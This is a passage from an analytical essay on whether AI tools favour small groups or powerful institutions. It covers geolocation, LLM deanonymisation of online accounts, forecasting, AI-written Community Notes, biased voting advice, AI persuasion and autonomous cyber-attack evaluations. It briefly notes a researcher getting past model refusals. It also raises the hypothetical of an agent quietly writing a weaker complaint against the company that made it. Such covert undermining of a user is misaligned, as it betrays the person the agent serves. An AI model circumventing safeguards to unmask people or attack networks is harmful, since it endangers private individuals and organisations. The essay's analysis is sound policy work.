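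Large errors are still common. The model with the best continent score in the same test put 11% of the places on the wrong continent, and its average error was 900 km. Accuracy also depends heavily on the photos. *Skill-Conditioned Visual Geolocation for Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 came within 25 km for 37.8% of the pictures in one collection but only 18% in a harder one. Newer models may do better, but progress has not been steady. GIJN's *Updated Test of 24 LLMs for Geolocation* reported that GPT-5 did considerably worse than OpenAI's earlier o4-mini-high in Bellingcat's 2025 comparison. OpenAI had just withdrawn the older model, which shows that small investigators can suddenly lose a model they rely on.

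The models' explanations are less trustworthy than their answers. James Hays, one of the Georgia Tech researchers, says experts found many invented details in the explanations, often ones consistent with the correct location. He suspects that the models recognise a country first and then generate reasons. This matters because Bellingcat's case depended on details that other people could check. A correct guess with invented reasons can tell an investigator where to look, but can't serve as evidence of the location.

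Checking a claim about a location is harder still. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *GeoContext*, asked five models whether a photo came from within 150 metres of a stated place. They measured performance with a formula from signal detection theory:

d′ = z(share of true claims accepted) − z(share of false claims accepted)

Here z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, so that accepting every claim does not raise a model's score. At d′ = 1, a model with no bias towards yes or no would accept about 69% of true claims and 31% of false ones. None of the five models reached d′ = 1. When they accepted a false claim, they reported at least 80% confidence in 83.8% of cases.

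Zhang and Wang also gave the models a true but imprecise hint about where each photo was taken, such as "near" a landmark. When the photo contained few useful clues, the models mostly repeated the hint. Someone who already suspects a particular place or person can easily get an AI to repeat that suspicion.

### Naming the people behind anonymous accounts

Many people post under a false name and assume that nobody will take the trouble to identify them. Researchers have known for decades that a few facts are often enough to identify someone. One study found that the combination of zip code, birth date and gender was unique for 87% of Americans. But identifying someone from ordinary posts usually took a skilled investigator hours, so few people did it except for important targets. In 2023, Robin Staab and colleagues found that language models could infer attributes such as location and income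 from what people write online, which mainly makes this work cheaper.

Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tested whether AI could identify the people behind online accounts by name. To avoid exposing people who wanted to stay anonymous, they chose 338 members of Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, who had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn profiles. They removed names, links and other direct identifiers, and gave an AI agent a description based on what remained. The agent correctly identified 226 people (67%) and named the wrong person 25 times, so 90% of the names it gave were correct. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4, or roughly $1.50 to $6 per correct name.

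The agent did less well with two smaller groups of Reddit users, identifying between 25% and 52% of them at a precision of 72% to 90%. Lermen and colleagues also tested the agent on interviews with scientists, which Anthropic had published after removing some identifying details. The agent seems to have identified 9 of the 33 scientists who had discussed their past research, though the researchers had to judge the matches themselves.

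In a larger experiment, the researchers searched about 89,000 Hacker News accounts for the people behind 987 LinkedIn profiles. When set to answer only if it was very confident, the system found 45.1% of them at 99% precision. An older method that didn't use language models found 0.1%.

These shares are probably too high for people who try to stay anonymous, because somebody who links an account to their real name has little reason to be careful in their posts. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge this, and also found that people who reveal more are much easier to match. At 90% precision, they matched the posts of 3.1% of people who had mentioned only one film in both of the film forums being compared, and 48.1% of those who had mentioned at least ten.

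The precision can also fall when the tool searches for people who may not be there. In the main experiments, every target had a match to find. Suppose instead that a company searches 10,000 critical accounts for ones that belong to its employees, and that 100 of them do. If the tool finds half of those and wrongly connects an employee to 1% of the other 9,900 accounts, it produces 50 correct names and 99 wrong ones. Two-thirds of the accused employees would be innocent, although the tool makes few mistakes per account. (The numbers are invented.)

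Identifying someone costs a few dollars, so a jealous former partner can afford it, as can a criminal who has stolen data and wants to know whom to extort. This increases the risk of misuse by raising both the number of people who might try and their chance of success. The targets can do little to protect themselves, because they cannot take back years of posts that somebody may already have copied.

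### What governments gain

Governments can use the same public material, along with police files, border records and intercepted messages. AI reduces the work of reviewing material, so it is most valuable to whoever has the most left to review. Human Rights Watch could search two public sources, while an intelligence service may have millions of recorded calls that nobody has had time to listen to. Governments rarely reveal what their AI systems find, so this comparison is a judgement based on their opportunities rather than on measured gains.

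Powers of arrest widen the gap between what governments and private groups can do to the people they identify. When Human Rights Watch identifies a commander, it can publish his name and ask others to act. Burkina Faso's government has forced dozens of critics, including journalists, judges and lawyers, into military service. A judge investigating a massacre by militiamen received his conscription notice in August 2024 and spent four months at the front.

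A journalist's sources may therefore be the first people AI exposes. Nearly all the victims and witnesses who spoke to Human Rights Watch were extremely anxious about retaliation, and it withheld the names of everyone it interviewed and some of the locations. The interviews with scientists suggest that removing a name may not protect someone whose story is distinctive. A farmer who has published nothing online would be harder for an AI agent to find than a scientist with a list of papers. But local officials may already know who lost nineteen relatives and in which village, so they could identify the farmer without searching online.

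Open-source investigators also help governments directly. Communications of the ACM's *The AI Spy* mentions Sedition Hunters, an online community that helped the FBI identify people who took part in the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. It is hard to say whether this empowers small groups or the state, since the volunteers chose whom to look for but only the state could prosecute.

The state's advantage has limits. According to The Economist, the US government could buy up almost all the relevant commercial satellite images before the 2001 invasion of Afghanistan, but too many companies now sell them for this to work. Governments can no longer count on hiding activity that is visible from space or a roadside. Ordinary people can now expose institutions, but they have probably lost more privacy than the institutions have.

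### Wrong names and the rules that might prevent them

After the Boston Marathon bombing in 2013, internet users studied photos of the crowd and named several innocent people as suspects. The Economist argues that when an open-source investigation goes wrong, competing investigations are often the best way to correct it. This worked for the billboard in Luhansk because the question stayed open long enough for others to check, and a wrong answer would not have hurt a private person. But a person wrongly named as a bomber needs the correction before thousands of people repeat the accusation.

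AI could make such mistakes more common. A crowd used to need some patient, skilled people to produce a plausible accusation. Now one person can ask a chatbot whether a blurry figure was near the scene and get a confident answer with invented reasons. Columbia Journalism Review's *Why AI Models Are Bad at Verifying Photos* gives a similar warning about using chatbots to check news photos.

PolicyEd's *How Open-Source Information Is Changing Intelligence* recommends shared ethical norms and quality standards for organisations that do this work. The Berkeley Protocol, which the UN human rights office and the University of California, Berkeley published in 2020, already sets a detailed standard for collecting, preserving and verifying online evidence. Human Rights Watch sent its findings to Burkina Faso's justice and defence ministers, and to JNIM, before publishing them. Professional investigators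 have a reason to follow such rules because they have reputations to protect, but an anonymous crowd like the one that accused the bystanders in Boston does not.

Limits on identifying private people could apply to investigators, AI companies or the data. Human Rights Watch left out links that might endanger the person who made a post or someone visible in it. Lermen and colleagues did not publish their agent or its instructions. AI companies train their models to refuse some requests, but an earlier researcher had already got past such safeguards with the same interviews. Lermen and colleagues identified more of the scientists without using his method. Refusals may still stop someone who is acting on impulse.

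In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation limits what people may do with information about any identifiable person, even if it is already public. It exempts purely personal or household activities and requires member states to provide exceptions for journalism. These exceptions are reasonable, but a stalker who keeps his findings to himself may be able to claim the personal exemption, leaving the police to rely on laws against stalking. Privacy International's *Nowhere to Hide?* warns that AI can turn an ordinary photo into sensitive personal information and that it is often unclear who is accountable.

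Stricter data rules would also affect investigators. Data brokers buy and sell records of where people's phones have been. Bellingcat used phone data from brokers to identify the Russian agents who poisoned the opposition leader Alexei Navalny in 2020. The following year, similar data exposed a senior Catholic priest in the United States as a user of a gay dating app, and he resigned. A ban on selling such data could have protected both the priest and the agents. It would hardly have reduced the ability of Russia's security services to find people, since they have other ways to do so.

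### Can the tool tell scrutiny from stalking?

An AI assistant can distinguish some clear cases, such as a request to locate a column of tanks and a request to locate the bedroom window shown in a woman's selfie. Refusing to find out where a named private person lives would hinder people who investigate armies very little. The assistant could also give only the country or region where a personal photo was taken, which would satisfy most curious users and be much less useful to a stalker.

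But investigations of powerful people often depend on posts by people with little power. Bellingcat linked the convoy to a Russian brigade partly through ordinary soldiers' profiles, and one clue was a photo of a promotion certificate. An assistant that refused to analyse private people's profiles would not have helped with this, but one that agreed would also have to consider the same request from someone who was looking for a deserter and might say he was a journalist.

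Staged access, which would give the full capability only to vetted users, could help established newsrooms and human rights groups. Its weakness is that somebody has to decide who qualifies. Bellingcat was new in 2014 and had little work to show a vetting committee. Burkina Faso's government has blocked Human Rights Watch's website and would certainly not approve the group for access.

Purpose-built tools offer more control than a general assistant. Human Rights Watch's software searched for military units and officers in material from one state broadcaster and one platform used by an armed group, so nobody could have used the resulting database to find a former partner. This protection came from the choice of sources and questions, not from the language model. A government that used similar software on livestreams from a protest would get a searchable list of protesters.

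## Forecasting, fact-checking and political persuasion

Even a careful investigation changes little if most people never hear about it or don't believe it. Sense-making tools help people judge what is true, what is likely and what matters, and their advocates hope they will make it harder for anyone to gather power unnoticed. Forethought's *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026) describes nineteen of these and related tools that AI could soon make possible. One would trace a claim back to its origin. Another would show how reliable a politician's past statements on a subject were, and a third would highlight sentences that are persuasive but misleading. Others would supply forecasts on demand or help large groups negotiate.

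A forum post, *Epistemic interventions are a promising way to reduce power concentration*, explains how such tools might protect democracy. (Its author calls it a half-hour note and deliberately gives only the optimistic case.) Many ways of taking power need other people's consent. A president needs a majority of voters to remove limits on his power by referendum, and a party needs a majority in parliament to do it by legislation. If everyone correctly understood their own interests, both attempts would fail unless the change served most people. Courts and legislators also respond to public opinion, so they would resist such attempts more firmly.

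The post also cites research that treats coups as coordination games. A soldier's decision to join depends largely on whether he expects other soldiers to join, so plotters have a reason to seize the broadcaster and announce that they have already won. Reliable news about which units had joined could stop a weak coup, though it might also help a strong one.

The author concedes that a very powerful executive could ignore public opinion, but answers that people should have foreseen this and organised against it. But people who foresee a danger may still not act, because each would rather someone else took the risk. Seeing events clearly also helps less if, as 80,000 Hours fears, a leader with enough AI workers no longer needs many people's consent. Schneier and Sanders point out in *Will AI Strengthen or Undermine Democracy?* that newly elected leaders struggle to impose their will on a large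 civil service, but can easily change the instructions of an AI system that does the same work.

### How many people need to use them

Some of these tools would be useful even if few people used them. A journalist with automated investigation tools can publish her findings to a million readers who have never used them. A lawyer or an economist who traces claims to their sources can give better evidence to a court or a parliament. The post's author thinks that tools for reflection could matter a great deal even if only a handful of important decision-makers used them.

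Other tools work only if many people use them. Highlighting misleading rhetoric gives a politician little reason to be honest unless many voters see the highlights and trust them. Some uses of coordination tools also require most of civil society to take part.

Developers will probably start with tools that need only a few users, because finding those users is much easier than changing the habits of a whole country. But the few users who matter most are often already powerful, and the post's author acknowledges that forecasting for elites could also serve harmful ends. Tools for journalists and public-interest lawyers fit differential empowerment better, but they still depend on the public believing what journalists and lawyers say.

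### Forecasts for a few dollars

Forecasting is the sense-making tool with the clearest recent progress. Metaculus (2026), a company that runs forecasting competitions, reported in February that its professional forecasters were still ahead of AI and projected that AI could overtake them by mid-2027. On 5 September, an AI won the company's seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Contestants predicted things like the price of oil and whether any US state or EU country would restrict data centres. Those whose predictions were closest to the truth for longest scored the most points.

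Jeffrey Liang, who lives in Texas, built the winning forecaster alone, in less than 150 hours and for a couple of thousand dollars. It beat four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million between them. Such forecasters are built on general language models, so a lone developer benefits from the huge sums that AI companies have already spent on training.

The best systems add methods of their own. Several models may investigate different parts of a question and then debate the answer. Developers can also give an AI only the information available on a past date, check how well it predicts what happened next, and try again with different instructions, which wouldn't work with a person who already knows the result. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the start-up Preseen, describes speed and thoroughness as AI's main advantage. For one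 question, Preseen's agent read Ethiopian election results in Amharic.

The Metaculus Cup is a single tournament, so its result is weak evidence that AI has overtaken the best humans. Its entrants are not necessarily the best forecasters, so the result does not confirm that AI has overtaken Metaculus's professionals. Telling the Future cites better evidence from the Forecasting Research Institute, which found in July that AI agents were statistically indistinguishable from skilled human forecasters on its own set of questions.

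These results are also weak evidence of how well AI would make the forecasts that someone worried about a seizure of power would need. The Cup covers about four months, and a forecaster at the start-up Mantic thinks people still forecast better than AI over periods of years. The important questions are also often conditional, such as how an emergency law would affect the chance of a free election. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested this about a year earlier. Even an accurate answer could mislead, because governments that pass emergency laws are often already in crisis, and unfree elections may follow such laws even if the laws didn't cause them.

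AI has made forecasts far cheaper. A forecast from a team of top human forecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while the start-up FutureSearch charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes. Astral Codex Ten estimates that general assistants such as ChatGPT are only about six months behind the specialised forecasting systems. A residents' group could now ask an AI how likely a developer is to finish a promised school on time, and the answer would be just as useful to them if the developer had the same forecast.

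A betting market is different, because one person's profit comes from another's mistake. In The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, Preseen co-founder Veniamin Veselovsky says hedge funds are usually the quickest to buy AI forecasts. He expects AI systems to dominate public prediction markets soon, leaving little profit for ordinary users without expensive tools. His co-founder turned $35 into about $1.9 million on one such market in seven months, but that was the sixth-best return in the market's history, so it doesn't show what other people with small savings could expect.

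### Fact-checks that both sides accept

Community Notes, the fact-checking system on the social network X, is the closest thing to a sense-making tool with a mass audience. Volunteers write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate them. X shows a note to everyone only if people who usually disagree both find it helpful. To work this out, its software fits a formula to all the ratings, roughly

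rating = average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's slant)

A note's helpfulness score rises when left-leaning and right-leaning raters both like it, because the note's slant can't explain their ratings. If only left-leaning raters like it, the software can attribute the ratings to its slant, and the score stays low.

Since September 2025, outsiders have been able to connect AI systems that propose notes. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran their own AI writer for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 that people wrote about the same posts. Raters could mark a note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). In a model that divided raters into three political groups, the AI notes scored about 0.10 higher than the human notes with neutral and left-leaning raters, but only about 0.01 higher with right-leaning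 raters. The advantage was largest on subjects with well-established sources, such as health.

X nevertheless showed a smaller share of the AI notes than of the human ones, 13% compared with 18%. Li and Bakker attribute this at least partly to timing. AI writers receive a post only after enough users have flagged it, and late notes attract fewer ratings, which lowers their scores. When they counted only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher for helpfulness on average, but the difference in how many would have qualified for display was too small to be reliable.

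Miller, Baxter and colleagues, who work on Community Notes at SpaceXAI, report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026) that X's own AI writer wrote 52% of the notes X showed in June 2026. The number of helpful notes per day, from people and AI together, rose by 86% in about a year. Among posts with a helpful note, 42% had only AI notes, and many of those might otherwise have had none. Notes seem to slow the spread of posts. Miller and colleagues cite Slaughter and colleagues, who found that reposts fell by 46% after a note appeared.

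Readers probably gain from this, but the company that owns the platform has become the main author of its fact-checks. Of the 65 accounts that had begun the qualifying process for AI writers, some of them the company's own, 32 published notes and 19 were still active. The company's AI writer has to follow the same submission rules as the others, and its software is open source. However, X forbids developers to train frontier models on its content, while the company has trained a special version of its Grok model on Community Notes data.

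The volunteers can still reject a bad note, but they can only rate notes that have been proposed, so the ratings wouldn't reveal it if an AI writer consistently overlooked misleading posts by its owner's allies. People can fill such gaps, and 30% of posts with a helpful note had only human-written ones. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) describes another system that involves people more closely. Since February 2026, Grok has also drafted notes that volunteers then improve with ratings and suggestions.

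### Which party should I vote for?

An AI assistant can also help voters directly by comparing their opinions with the parties' programmes. Atkinson (2026), in *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, gave Google's Gemini 3 Flash the policy views of 6,022 Germans and asked which party each should choose. For most of them, the recommended party matched their views better than their own choice did. The improvement was greatest for people with little formal education or interest in politics, which is what differential empowerment aims for.

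But Gemini recommended the far-right AfD about one and a half times as often as a standard method of matching voters with parties did. Gemini almost never recommended two parties on the left, Die Linke and the BSW. Atkinson warns that such biases are extremely difficult to trace.

In Japan, AI models leaned the other way. During the 2026 election, Miyazaki and Hall (2026), in *Why Do AI Models Tell Left-Wing Voters to Support the Communist Party?*, gave 36,300 invented voter profiles to five models from OpenAI, Google and xAI. When a profile included opposition to changing the constitution, the models were 37 to 98 percentage points more likely to recommend the Japanese Communist Party, depending on the model. Other parties held the same position, and one of the other left-of-centre parties was larger. When profiles included no opinions, four of the five models almost never recommended the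 Communists.

Miyazaki and Hall attribute the shifts towards the Communists to the information available to the models. The Communist Party lets AI systems access its website and newspaper, while major Japanese news organisations block them. Some of the models also wrongly treated the party's newspaper as independent journalism. This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because xAI's Grok cited national newspapers more than any other kind of source and still had the largest shifts.

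If they are right, a party can gain influence over AI advice by publishing a lot of free material. That could help small parties, but new ones may lose out. The models rarely recommended Team Mirai, so a voter who relied on a chatbot might never have heard of it. The party's founder, Takahiro Anno, used an AI avatar to answer more than 8,000 questions from voters when he ran for governor of Tokyo in 2024. The party won eleven seats, its first in Japan's lower house, according to Schneier on Security's *Japan’s Team Mirai Uses Tech to Bolster Democracy, Not Undermine It* (2026).

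### An adviser the user doesn't own

Shareholders can vote on hundreds of company proposals, and many follow the recommendations of professional advisers such as ISS. In *Beyond Bias* (Lee and Souther, 2026), an AI model given ISS's guidelines made the same recommendation as ISS on 75% of shareholder proposals. A small investor could therefore use AI to get the kind of advice that until now has mainly served large funds.

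Andrew Hall, the political economist who worked on the Japanese study, also found in his own experiment that AI could reproduce professional advice well. But small changes in the wording of a proposal easily reversed the recommendation. He mentions this only briefly in his essay *Building Political Superintelligence*, in the newsletter Free Systems, and gives no figures. If the weakness is common, it favours whoever writes the proposal. A company with good lawyers could test fifty versions on the popular AI models and submit whichever got the most favourable recommendations.

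Hall wants everyone to have an AI delegate that follows politics for them, watches school board meetings, claims benefits and files comments on new regulations. He objects to today's agents mainly because their users don't own them, and the company that runs the model can change its behaviour at any time. He asks what would happen if someone told an agent to file a complaint against the company that made it.

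An agent that refused to file the complaint would at least alert its user. An agent that filed a badly written one would be more worrying, because few users could tell. Hall wants companies to owe users something like a fiduciary duty, the obligation a lawyer has to put the client's interests first, and he wants technical means of detecting violations. The duty would be hard to enforce without such means, because a user sees only the complaint the agent wrote and not the better one it could have written.

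### AI against debate champions

These tools are supposed to help people make up their own minds, but AI is now also very good at changing people's minds on someone else's behalf. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people in 18,978 online conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, without being told which, and then rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

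The human persuaders included winners of a persuasion tournament, debaters who had competed at world championships, and professional canvassers who had held a median of about 10,000 conversations. They could prepare in advance and win cash prizes of up to £1,000. Across the first two experiments, AI moved opinions by 13.9 points more than the control conversation did.

| Persuader | Points behind AI |
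|---|---|
| Elite debaters | 6.0 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 5.9 |
| AI limited to human speed and message length | 4.2 |

The coaching gave 43 debaters two four-hour sessions with a tool that let them argue with the AI and see what it would have written in their place. They used more facts afterwards, but their improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. None of the 275 human persuaders in these two experiments was reliably better than the AI.

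The AI's advantage seems to come from quantity. It wrote 294 words per message, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write at human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after the conversation. Compared with the control group, canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, and AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

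Most of the effect on opinions had disappeared when the researchers contacted participants again after five to ten months. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. About four and a half months after the charity experiment, neither AI nor canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation.

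The setting also favoured AI in some ways. The participants had volunteered for paid surveys, and few voters would spend 14 minutes typing to a stranger about policy. The human persuaders couldn't paste in prepared text, as campaigners normally could. Canvassers may do better face to face, and people may listen more to friends. So the experiments establish that AI is better at only one part of political persuasion, written argument with willing strangers.

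### Reach still costs money

Hackenburg and colleagues say AI persuasion could strengthen the powerful, because rich organisations could use it more and AI companies could decide which causes their models will argue for. But they also suggest that cheap persuasion could help small charities and activists compete with richer rivals.

A rough calculation shows when it would. The canvassers in the experiment earned £140 an hour, so a 14-minute conversation cost about £33. Suppose that an AI conversation costs 10 pence and that a campaign spends £5 on advertising to find each person willing to talk. (The last two figures are invented.)

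| | £10,000 campaign | £1 million campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations with canvassers | 260 | 26,000 |
| Conversations with AI | 2,000 | 196,000 |

Both campaigns can talk to more than seven times as many people as before, but the ratio hardly changes, as in the deposit dispute. The richer campaign still reaches about a hundred times as many people as the poorer one. Once conversations are nearly free, almost the whole budget goes on finding people to talk to, and AI persuasion does not make that cheaper.

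The small campaign catches up somewhat if the rich one runs out of people to talk to. If only 50,000 voters in the area are willing to talk at all, the ratio falls to about 25 to 1. The rich campaign could then talk to the same voters again shortly before the election. This might be worthwhile because the effects fade, but nobody has yet tested whether repetition maintains them. A small charity gains most when it has never been able to afford skilled fundraisers but people already visit its website, because AI provides the skill and the charity doesn't have to pay to reach people.

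A fake charity gains in the same way. It could hold almost the same conversation with a donor as Save the Children, but give a different bank account. AI companies can try to refuse to help, but the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025) reports that small, widely available models can be made as persuasive as the largest ones. This limits AI companies' ability to choose who gets a good advocate and to stop fraud.

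Getting a message to a government office can cost almost nothing. US agencies invite the public to comment on many decisions before making them. In October 2019, Max Weiss, a student at Harvard, used an AI text generator to write 1,001 comments on Idaho's proposed changes to Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes, and submitted them to the federal agency in charge. They made up more than half of the 1,810 comments it received. When Weiss asked people to tell the AI comments from human ones, they did about as well as random guessing. He then told the agency what he had done and withdrew his comments.

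An earlier case suggests that both companies and individuals would use this in earnest. New York's attorney general found that nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments the US telecommunications regulator received about its internet rules in 2017 were fake. Broadband companies had paid for 8.5 million of them, and a 19-year-old student had submitted 7.7 million on the other side with simple software. The student nearly matched the industry's volume, and the people harmed were those who had written real comments. Agencies can reduce the damage by weighing arguments instead of counting comments, as they are already supposed to do. Language models make this harder because they can give every fake comment a different, reasonable argument.

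### Can AI inform without persuading?

Evidence from Hackenburg and colleagues suggests that AI uses much the same technique to inform and to persuade, which would make it hard for society to spread AI that informs while restricting AI that persuades. In the first three experiments, they instructed the AI to persuade by providing information. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of checkable claims per conversation accounted for 89% of the variation in how persuasive the groups were. The average number of accurate claims accounted for 75%.

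Participants mostly couldn't tell which claims were accurate. The share of false claims in a conversation had almost no relation to whether people thought their partner had lied, and false claims made them feel just as well informed as true ones. Even under a strict ban on false claims, an AI can mislead people about a housing policy by explaining only the evidence for the policy.

A better way to distinguish informing from persuading is to ask who chose the conclusion and who can check it. The AI in these experiments was told to support one side. An AI that writes a Community Note has to satisfy raters on both sides. A forecaster has to give a probability before anyone knows the outcome, and about 70% of the events it gives a 70% chance should happen. Neither check is complete, because raters can share a mistaken belief and a forecaster with an excellent record on oil prices may be poor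 at predicting coups.

Voting advice has no such check, so it carries the greatest danger of misplaced trust. A voter sees one recommendation and cannot know what the model told everyone else. If an assistant with a million users moved 2% of them to a different party, it would shift 20,000 votes without giving any of them a reason to be suspicious. Miyazaki and Hall needed thousands of answers to find a pattern much larger than that.

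Forethought also warns that people may become attached to early, imperfect tools and then be slow to accept better ones. It proposes public tests that compare AI systems for bias, flattery and manipulation. A few universities or consumer groups could run these tests for millions of users, although a company could train its model to do well on tests it knows in advance. Users can at least reword their questions or ask for the strongest argument for another party, and distrust advice that changes too easily.

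### Helping bad actors to cooperate

Accurate tools can still be misused. Oliver Sourbut, who works on software for better reasoning, warns against helping malicious people, or AI systems beyond human control, to reason and coordinate. Better coordination can help people collude to form a cartel or an oligarchy. He also fears a feedback loop in which a group with better foresight gains money and influence, then uses them to improve its foresight or to confuse everyone else. A hedge fund that spends its profits on private forecasting data has already taken the first step in this loop, though its aims are much more modest.

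He advises choosing tools that favour good uses and thinking carefully about who gets them. This is easier for some tools than for others. A tool that traces claims to their origins mainly hurts people who make claims up. An automated negotiator, which finds deals that every party would accept, could help tenants organise a rent strike or help their landlords fix rents.

Tenants might still gain more than landlords from easier coordination, because a thousand tenants may have no practical way to agree on anything, while five landlords can already meet for dinner. But the landlords would need to keep only five people to their agreement, and they could do it in secret. A rent strike has to recruit hundreds of people, and the landlords would probably learn of it before it began through their own AI.

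## Finding software flaws: defenders with early access, criminals with ordinary access

Suppose a landlord's payment website has a flaw that exposes every tenant's bank details. An AI system that is good at finding flaws could help a tenant find and report it, or help a thief find it and copy the details.

The tenant's discovery doesn't protect anyone until the website's developer confirms the flaw, writes a fix, checks that the fix breaks nothing else, and releases it. If other landlords use the same software, each of them also has to install the new version. The thief can skip these steps, and developing an attack can be quick. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, a post by the software-security company Socket, reports that in one test, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra found several unknown flaws in an operating system and produced a working attack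 within 12 hours. OpenAI disclosed the findings but withheld the product names and the details of the attack, because affected systems might still lack a fix.

A fix can help attackers for a while, because they can compare the old version of a program with the new one to learn what the flaw was. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fix comes out on day 0, attackers need 20 days to work out how to attack the old version, and a hospital installs the fix on day 30. The hospital is exposed for 10 days. If AI shortens the attackers' work to one day, the hospital is exposed for 29 days, even though nobody has found a new flaw and its staff work as fast as before. A phone that updates itself on the first night is safe in both cases.

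The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) now advises organisations to fix flaws within hours instead of days, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The NCSC also wants them to replace internet-connected systems that they can't update, or take them offline. This is much easier for a shop with an old web server than for a hospital with a scanner that doctors use every day.

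### Attacks on simulated networks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, measures how well models can break into networks without human help. One of its tests, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, from first exploring the network to taking it over. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert 20 hours. In April 2026, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32 steps, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

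AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported in May that a newer version of Mythos Preview had succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, the difference could easily be luck. But the newer version also completed a second simulation that no earlier model had finished. Both simulated networks were easy targets, since nobody was defending them and setting off alarms carried no penalty.

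AISI has since built a harder network called Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted attack route. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced that both OpenAI models had taken over the network. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that an unrelated fault did not cut short (Mathur, *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*). The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, although it had achieved the best result on The Last Ones in an earlier comparison (The Decoder, *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*).

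GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. If failed attempts cost the same, a criminal who expected $10,000 from each successful break-in would profit even if only one attempt in 50 worked. But an ordinary customer could not simply buy those runs, because AISI had switched off the safeguards that make the public models refuse such work.

The test was also easier than a real attack. The network had automatic protection, but no security team watched it or responded to alarms. AISI had turned off one of Windows' protections for technical reasons, and a setup mistake let the models start further inside the network than intended. However, AISI notes that a person guiding the model might have improved the results. AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker, which matters most for assessing misuse by small groups.

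Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, warned that the result does not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation or get past a capable security team. But he considered it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* adds that Zero Energy may be more secure than many real networks.

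Strong defences still seem to help. The security company Irregular, which tested GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI, reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real systems, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and according to Socket, neither model solved any of the seven challenges in the hardest group. The organisations most at risk from these models are therefore those that can't afford strong defences.

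### Three levels of access

If the same search helps attackers and defenders, AI companies can still favour defenders by letting them search first. Ee, Covino and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetry by Design*, a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), call this "differential access". They propose three levels, which become stricter as the capability becomes more dangerous:

- Promote Access is for lower-risk capabilities. The company makes them openly available and actively encourages important defenders to use them.
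- Manage Access is for medium-risk capabilities. The company controls who gets them and gives priority to certain defenders.
- Deny by Default is for the most dangerous capabilities. Almost nobody gets them, but a few defenders still do, so that they can prepare for attackers who later obtain something similar.

Even the strictest level is therefore a form of staged access. The right level depends on the defender as well as the model. A company with a security team can use a list of a thousand possible flaws to fix its software. Without such a team, it may be unable to act on the list, which could help attackers if it leaked.

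Defenders keep their advantage until attackers have a comparable model. Haigh expects open-weight models with abilities like Astra's to appear during 2027. Suppose attackers catch up six months after the first defenders get access. A browser maker that gets the model on the first day and needs three months to find flaws, write fixes and send them to users would finish with three months to spare. A two-person company that makes appointment software for clinics might get the model in month 4, need five months, and finish three months after attackers catch up.

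A head start helps defenders less against states. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says most assessments suggest that China already has models with similar abilities or will develop them in just under a year. Staged access does more to delay criminals who depend on models other people have built.

R Street Institute's *AI makes the cybersecurity game faster not new* questions whether restricting the best models is the right approach. It argues that AI hasn't changed the basic problem, because software will always have flaws that defenders have to find and fix. That is a good reason to fund fixes but a weaker reason to give everyone the strongest tools at once, because speed determines whether a hospital installs a fix before or after an attack.

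### What early access produced

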